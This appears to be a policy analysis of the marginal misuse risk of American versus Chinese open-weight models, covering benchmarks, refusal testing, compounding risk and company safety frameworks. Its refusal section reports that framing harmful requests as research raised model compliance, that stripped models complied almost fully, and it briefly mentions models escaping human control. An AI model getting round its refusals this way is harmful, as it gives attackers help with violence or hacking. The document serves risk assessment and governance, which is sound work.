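A finding that the 120b model is below the danger threshold can reasonably cover the absolute risk of the weaker 20b model, but it doesn't settle the smaller model's marginal risk, because its competitors are weaker too. OpenAI's own scores show that gpt-oss-20b lost much more in knowledge than in coding. It scored 71.5% against the 120b model's 80.1% on GPQA, a science test, without tools, and 60.7% against 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. The 120b model probably raised the hacking ability of open models slightly. If the 20b model kept most of that skill, it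 may have added more for laptop users than the 120b model did for people with data-centre chips. This is a guess based on coding scores.

The closest Chinese competitor at the time was probably Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba had updated in July 2025. In the December rankings that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce, it scored 1382 on Chatbot Arena, which measures user preference, slightly above the 1368 of gpt-oss-120b, an American model four times its size. But it scored only 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, which uses tests with right and wrong answers, while gpt-oss-120b scored 59. Its weights alone would fill a 16 GB machine at 4.25 bits per parameter, so it needs a slightly larger machine than gpt-oss-20b does.

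gpt-oss-20b may therefore have had a lead among models for ordinary computers in August 2025, and nobody has shown how large it was in any dangerous domain. The lead in coding did not last. Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B in April 2026, and the technology site Neoteric (2026) reports that it scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, about 16 points above gpt-oss-20b. A related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, runs in 22 GB of memory.

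These scores probably overstate how capable the small models are. The 77.2% score almost equals that of Thinking Machines' Inkling, which is more than 30 times as large and came out three months later. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. But it warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Anyone assessing a small American release in late 2026 should still start by comparing it with the small Qwen models. One such release is Muse Glimmer, a smaller Meta model that came out before Muse Spark Open, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*.

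Small models also matter because so many people can run them. If gpt-oss-20b gave a million people a tiny amount of extra help each, the total could be greater than if a few hundred people each got a larger amount. But people who can run only a small model tend to have less money and equipment for the rest of an attack. Limits on the hardware people have for running models probably matter most for crimes such as fraud, which require little beyond the model's output, and least for biological weapons, which require a laboratory.

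### Licences, hosting and tools

American models have no consistent licensing advantage over Chinese ones. gpt-oss and Beam use Apache 2.0, but so does Alibaba's Qwen3, and DeepSeek released R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence. Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open have stricter terms, although criminals can ignore them. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Meta has a similar rule. The newsletter Interconnected calls Moonshot's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

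The restriction has not kept Kimi models off American services. Databricks, an American data company, offers them on its platform. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, appears on a Hugging Face site for Dell customers that lists a compatible Dell server. The usual software also supports both countries' models. vLLM could run Kimi K3 on Nvidia and AMD chips the day the weights came out, and it also runs Muse Spark Open. By 2026 there was little difference in how easy American and Chinese releases were to get working, though American ones might once have been much easier.

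An equally capable American model most clearly changes availability for organisations that avoid Chinese models because of a government ban or their own security concerns. It gives them a new option, but this adds to misuse only if a malicious user is bound by the same rule. An employee planning to steal from their employer might be, if the office network blocks Chinese models and allows American ones. But that employee could use a Chinese model at home, where the employer has no logs. Outside attackers have even less reason to follow such rules.

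An American model could more plausibly add risk indirectly, by being built into office software, phones and customer-service tools that would never have included a Chinese one. It would then reach people who would not have looked for an open model, and some of them would try to misuse it. However, the company behind such a product can usually filter and monitor requests, so this is more like using a closed model than running the weights in private.

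### What the adoption figures show

From August 2024 to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, slightly more than American developers' 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In September 2025, 63% of the new fine-tuned or otherwise derived models on the site were based on Chinese models.

The second figure is more relevant to misuse, because less skilled attackers depend on versions that others have already modified. Most derived models are harmless, such as translations or versions for a particular industry. But if a country's models account for most new adaptations, they have almost certainly attracted many people who know how to modify them. Chinese models are therefore unlikely to have been so obscure or hard to adapt that attackers were waiting for an American one.

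Neither figure is a count of people, let alone malicious people. A single company's servers can download the same file thousands of times, while stolen or privately shared copies aren't counted at all. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that no central source has complete information, since anyone can run an open model on their own equipment. The figures are good evidence that Chinese models are easy to find and use, but they can't show how many extra people an American release would reach.

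### Whether American models refuse more

CAISI and SaferAI both found Chinese models more willing to help with dangerous requests than the American models they tested. But the American models that refuse most are often closed, and the pattern has exceptions.

In the broadest comparison, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 leading models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses of AI. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they refused at first but then gave the information anyway. About a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what is easy to find by web search.

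Anthropic's Claude and Abu Dhabi's Falcon3 ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest, along with two open models whose safeguards other people had removed. Claude, the only American model among the three safest, is closed. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that being open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones, and nationality doesn't seem to have either. A business that replaced MiniMax with an American open model might get one that refuses less.

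Refusals were also easy to get past without modifying anything. When the testers presented the same requests as research, the models' compliance rate rose from 17% to 42%. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only roughly a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and buying firearms. The testers regard their results as a minimum, because they asked single questions and covered only 26 of the 151 types of misuse they had identified.

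The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two models are a small sample, but the result suggests that modification would remove most of any difference in refusals between American and Chinese models.

The terrorism test compares the 27 models with web search, not with the open models people already had, so it can't show that any one of them added to the risk.

OpenAI's tests suggest that refusals may be weakest in gpt-oss-20b, the model most people can run. On a difficult set of conversations about violent wrongdoing, it avoided unsafe answers 74.4% of the time, compared with 81.7% for the larger gpt-oss-120b and 84.5% for the closed o4-mini. But gpt-oss-20b did better than gpt-oss-120b in some other categories, including extremism.

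### When an American model could lower risk

An American model that refuses more could reduce harm if people used it in place of a less guarded Chinese one. The same release could also attract people who would otherwise have used only web search, which would increase harm. Suppose $w$ would-be misusers switch from the Chinese model and $n$ come from web search. Let $h_C$, $h_A$ and $h_0$ be the chance that such a person gets usable help from the Chinese model, the American model and web search. The change in the number of people who get help is

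$$\Delta = n(h_A - h_0) - w(h_C - h_A)$$

An American release could reduce casual misuse even if the model is as capable as the Chinese one and anyone can download it. Casual misusers are people who ask a model for harmful help but would not modify it or spend long looking for another. In an example with invented numbers, the Chinese model helps 60% of them, the American model 40% and web search 10%. If 300 people switch to the American model from the Chinese one and 100 switch from web search, the number of people helped changes by $100 \times 0.3 - 300 \times 0.2 = -30$. At these rates, casual misuse falls whenever more than 1.5 people switch from the Chinese model for each person who switches from web search.

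This benefit depends on people giving up when the model refuses. The Chinese model is still available, and trying it may take only a few minutes. If half of the switchers whom the American model turns away go back to the Chinese one, the share of switchers who get help becomes

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.58$$

which is almost the original 60%. The switchers now account for 6 fewer cases of help instead of 60, while the newcomers still account for 30 more. The release has increased casual misuse by 24 cases, even if every newcomer gives up after a refusal.

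The people who switch are also unlikely to be the ones who pose the most risk. Someone writing ordinary software has little reason to care about refusals and may move to the American model, but someone who wants help with an attack has a strong reason to stay with the model that provides it. The Chinese model could therefore lose much of its market share and keep nearly as many malicious users. Strict refusals can also drive away legitimate security workers. Moonshot AI reports that OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of 80 tasks on Moonshot's in-house coding test, which includes some cybersecurity and safety work.

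Substitution does not work for determined attackers. They can remove the refusals from either model or get a copy from someone who has, so $h_A$ equals $h_C$ and the second term of the formula is zero. An American release can't lower their success rate as long as the Chinese weights remain downloadable. However, an American release can raise that rate slightly if the model runs on hardware they already own or has a skill the Chinese model lacks, and better refusals don't offset that increase.

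Casual misuse can still be serious. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which an AI tool assisted in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, with links to more than 70 deaths. That doesn't mean AI caused the deaths, and the count covers at least 11 tools without separating open models from closed ones. But some people who commit violence may well use whatever chatbot is at hand and not look for another if it refuses. A default model with stronger safeguards could keep them from getting AI help.

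Replacing a Chinese model with an American one is most likely to help where a business chooses the model and its users can't easily change it. If a homework app switches from a poorly guarded Chinese model to an American one that refuses more harmful requests, and adds its own filters, a teenager who asks it for instructions to hurt someone is less likely to get them. The business could get much of the same benefit by filtering the Chinese model, or by choosing a Chinese model that reliably refuses such requests. Substitution would reduce misuse by determined people only if the Chinese weights became hard to obtain everywhere, which an American ban could not achieve.

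## When every release is judged against the previous one

A release that adds only a little risk passes a marginal-risk test and joins the baseline for the next release. Bengio and colleagues warn that such increases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk, even if each looks acceptable on its own.

### Ten releases that all pass

Suppose a test accepts any open model that raises some measure of risk by no more than 10%, and each new model raises it by 5%. After $n$ releases the risk is

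$$R_n = R_0 \times 1.05^n$$

where $R_0$ is the risk at the start. Ten releases multiply it by about 1.63, so the risk is 63% higher although every model passed. A single release with the same total effect would have failed easily. The test therefore favours developers who split their progress into small steps. In 2026 those steps came quickly. Between June and October a new model took or matched the lead among open models about once a month, and at that rate ten releases take less than a year.

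Many tests could not detect a 5% improvement. gpt-oss scored 40.7% on the virology test that Meta used, so a model 5% better would score about 42.7%, but the margin of error on the difference between two models was about ten percentage points.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A pre-AI baseline contains only older technology, such as what existed in 2023. A post-AI baseline also includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever a more dangerous model is released. The paper reports that companies' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

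### Which American releases the objection reaches

A model that only matches the best existing one multiplies the risk by 1 rather than 1.05, so a hundred such releases would leave the total risk unchanged.

This reply covers several American releases fairly well. Meta's Code World Model did not beat the best existing open model on any dangerous-capability test for which Meta gave exact scores. Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling and Beam probably trailed the best open models in hacking, though nobody has published the tests needed to confirm this. The objection does apply to gpt-oss, which probably raised the open frontier slightly in hacking and laboratory troubleshooting. It is unknown whether Inkling-Small or Muse Spark Open raised the frontier, particularly in biology.

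The largest measured increases in hacking ability came from Chinese models. Kimi K3 scored about 32% higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which equals almost six successive 5% increases, although the score is not a measure of risk.

The reply also assumes that an attacker uses one model at a time. Suppose two models each solve 40 out of 100 hacking tasks. If they solve the same 40, the second adds nothing. If they have only 30 in common, an attacker with both can solve 50, a quarter more than with either alone. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) think dangerous models probably do complement each other in this way at least sometimes. The overlap can't be calculated from average scores, so developers would have to publish which tasks each model solved and compare the lists.

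Matching a rival's model also doesn't cancel risks that grow with the number of models or users. If each model independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two models escapes is almost 2%. Bad medical advice likewise reaches more people when more companies offer models that give it.

### Each side can point to the other

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both defended releases by pointing to open models, most of them Chinese. Chinese developers can likewise point to American models. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, write that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The precautions they recommend depend on a model's distance from the closed frontier, so a given Chinese release needs fewer of them when American closed models improve. An American company can then cite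 that Chinese release to defend its next open model.

If every developer strictly matched the best existing model, this loop would do no harm. Risk rises when developers tolerate small increases or measure badly. A company that overestimates its rival's model, or underestimates its own, will release a more capable model while believing the two are equal. Williams and colleagues note that competitive pressure encourages such mistakes.

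Judging each release against what is already available can also leave no developer responsible for harm that several cause together. Suppose two equally capable open models would allow 40 attacks a year, whether attackers had either or both, and the next best model would allow 10. Neither release adds any attacks if the other model is already available, but together they add 30 a year. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but courts in some countries would still hold all five owners liable.

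Knowing which of the two models came out first solves part of this problem. That release did add 30 attacks a year, so only the second developer can say that its own release added nothing. But the excuse becomes circular once companies cite releases that they merely expect, because each developer can then say that its rival was about to publish anyway.

A developer's marginal risk can be low because the total risk is very high. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply disputes this with an example of three developers who each carry an independent 80% risk of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is $1 - 0.2^3$, or 99.2%. Without one of the developers, it is still 96%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 3.2 percentage points,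 about a thirtieth of the total.

### What company policies allow when a rival goes first

By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published policies on severe AI risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of those policies refer, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors:

| Company and version | What others must have done | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
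| OpenAI, April 2025 | Developed or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards in that area, on several conditions |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Passed a danger threshold, or been about to, without equivalent safeguards, so as to pose a serious risk to the world | Lower its own required safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Made similarly capable models available with weaker security | Adjust the security it recommends for its own model |
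| Meta, February 2025 | Made the same catastrophe possible without Meta's model | Not count its own model as "critical" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Released tools or open-weight models | Consider the uplift its model gives beyond them |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Published research or tools, possibly including models | Count only material uplift beyond them |

OpenAI sets the most detailed conditions. It must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports this claim. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarises the same conditions. These conditions may not last, as the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to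 rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to rate Astra, a closed model, as the company's first to reach Critical in cyber.

Williams and colleagues worry that a company cannot reliably judge a competitor's capabilities or safeguards from outside. This is easier when the competitor's model is open, since anyone can download GLM-5.3, run it and try to remove its refusals. The effect on total risk is still hard to judge.

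When a rival's model is open, OpenAI's promise to stay more protective requires very little of a closed model, because almost any working filter protects better than none. It requires much more of an open release, because only a safeguard that users cannot easily remove would count, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data. The clause therefore gives OpenAI more room to loosen safeguards on a hosted service than to publish a dangerous model.

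Google DeepMind's clause, which covers protecting the weights from theft, comes closest to a rule about openness. The company may also lower that protection if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Under Meta's 2025 definition, a model is critical only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies have equally dangerous models, neither model is critical. Meta defines its lower levels, high and moderate, by the uplift a model gives. But if Meta still used this definition of critical in October 2026, part of the threshold test it cited for Muse Spark Open depended on which models its rivals had.

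Anthropic's 2025 clause let the company do less if a rival did less. It allowed the circular excuse because the rival only had to be on track to pass a threshold imminently. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, but it has made some commitments to follow them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

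Observers disagree about whether this is a retreat. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, points out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not match them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain commitments the company would not honor, but expresses concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

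### Whether the Chinese baseline depends on American conduct

An American developer who cites a Chinese model assumes that the model would exist anyway. If American companies helped create it, they are partly responsible for the capability they cite.

Published American weights helped Chinese developers in the past, when many of them built on Meta's Llama. There is only weak evidence that the releases of 2025 and 2026 had the same effect. Mowshowitz warned that Chinese companies could learn from gpt-oss, but this was a prediction. The later American models mostly trailed the best Chinese ones, which limits what Chinese developers could learn from them, and Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data from a Chinese model. Still, the training data and recipes that Nvidia released with Nemotron might help even a company that is ahead of Nvidia overall.

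The evidence is stronger for distillation, which here means training on the answers of closed American models. The two House committees found that Chinese developers copy American models in bulk. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, specifically accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's closed model Fable.

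The Decoder supports this with an inference from K3's test results. K3 did well on general tests but much worse at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would collect many examples of programming but few of exploitation. The pattern fits the accusation but doesn't prove it, because a company that put less effort or computing power into hacking would produce the same gap. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips, which would be another source of its progress.

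Distillation also seems to explain less of Chinese models' ability in hacking than in other areas. GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits by the autumn, although the filters on closed American models are meant to keep that kind of answer from outsiders. Distillation could still help indirectly, because models that get better at programming tend to get better at exploitation, as Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of any Chinese model's hacking ability came from American models' answers. If Anthropic's new defences against copying work and Chinese models fall further behind, that would suggest that distillation mattered a great deal.

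Withholding American weights would not stop this kind of copying, which relies on access to closed models. But publishing the weights of a leading model could make it worse, because a rival could remove the refusals and generate as many hacking examples as it wanted, without filters or account bans.

Competitive pressure has the least evidence behind it, and that evidence is mixed. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro eight days after Meta released Muse Spark Open, but a model of that size must have been in training long before Meta's release. Chinese companies gain users and investment by undercutting American prices with open models, but concern about Mythos strengthened China's wish to protect its own best models, which would slow improvement in the open baseline. The pressure is easier to see in the United States, where Reflection built Beam to compete with GLM-5.2 and members of Congress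 want an American alternative to Chinese open models.

Even a modest American influence could matter after many releases. If each release raised the risk by 5%, and American conduct accounted for a fifth of that increase, ten releases would raise the risk by 63% with American conduct and 48% without it. The one-fifth figure is invented, and the real fraction could be close to zero for hacking and higher for general ability.

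### A fixed baseline date

One remedy is to compare every release with the tools available on a fixed date. In the ten-release example, a rule that allowed at most 20% more risk than at the start would block the fourth release, which would bring the total increase to almost 22%.

Companies already use fixed baselines in parts of their policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI's High threshold in biology measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures one of its weapons thresholds against a world without generative AI. Anthropic compares a model's help with novel weapons to what a team could do with the best models of 2023. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, but its rival clause then lets OpenAI relax the safeguards the model needs.

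Judging releases against the tools available on a fixed date gets harder as time passes, because testers would need to recreate those tools and find people who haven't gained skills from newer ones. This rule also blocks harmless releases once other models have passed the limit.

That drawback is largest if only the United States adopts the rule. American companies could not publish a model equal to GLM-5.3, so defenders who cannot use Chinese software would have no equivalent, while attackers would still have GLM-5.3. The rule would still prevent American steps such as the one gpt-oss probably made. If three of the ten steps were American and nobody else would have taken them, the total rise would be 41% instead of 63%. If Chinese companies took those steps a few months later, the rule would only have delayed that part of the rise.

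If only China adopted the rule, Chinese companies would lose users and influence, and any further advance in the open frontier would come from other countries. American developers would soon have no newer Chinese model to cite.

### Absolute capability limits

An absolute limit forbids open release of any model that can do a specified thing, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, regardless of which other models are already available. Because it doesn't depend on a baseline, a series of small steps cannot carry open models past it. But risk can still accumulate below the limit, and someone has to decide where to set it. OpenAI's refusal to publish its thresholds for gpt-oss shows how hard such a limit can be for outsiders to check.

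Companies have had mixed success in keeping to limits that their competitors don't share. Anthropic says its previous policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did. It dropped that commitment because a developer that paused might leave the most careless ones to set the pace. By contrast, Axios reported that OpenAI paused training on Astra and other work for two weeks in 2026 because of the model's possible cyber capabilities, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. But a company can restart training whenever it likes, so a pause is a smaller sacrifice than a permanent ban on publishing a model.

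An absolute limit adopted by only one country has no downside while that country's models are below it. Once they pass it, the downsides resemble those of a fixed date. Under an American limit, attackers could still use any Chinese models that had passed it. If China limited hacking capability, as Beijing's draft export rules could end up doing, an American release above that limit would be more dangerous because the American lead would last longer.

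### The tests in the 2026 framework

In the November 2026 framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues propose both comparing a model with a baseline and testing the worst an attacker could do with it. Developers would tamper with their own models by fine-tuning, editing, merging and other methods, and give auditors full access to the weights. Developers would repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release.

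The results sort models into three zones. Developers may release a green model in full, but only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions without refusals. A yellow model needs extra measures such as staged release or access for vetted users. Developers suspend the release of a red model. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of staged access. Z.ai gave it first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group, and finally to everyone. Z.ai was therefore judging its own release, and two weeks is a short delay for a model that could soon produce browser exploits.

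Tse and colleagues recognise the accumulation problem and ask developers to review periodically whether the trend in capabilities has shifted the right threshold for release, but they set no limit on the total increase. They also let thresholds depend on how well society can absorb harm. This is sensible if defences have improved, but a developer could use optimistic assumptions about those defences to approve another small increase. A fixed baseline would make this easier to notice, because the developer would have to report the total increase as well as the latest one.

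Of these remedies, testing would be the least burdensome for one country to adopt alone. American developers would mainly need staff time and computing, and their releases would be delayed by some weeks. If only Chinese developers adopted testing and published the scores, they would take on the same burden while giving American companies better evidence about the baseline, especially in biology, where there is so little now. Neither country would have to give up a release that passed its tests. This makes the framework easier to adopt than a firm limit, but it may also make it less effective at stopping the accumulation.
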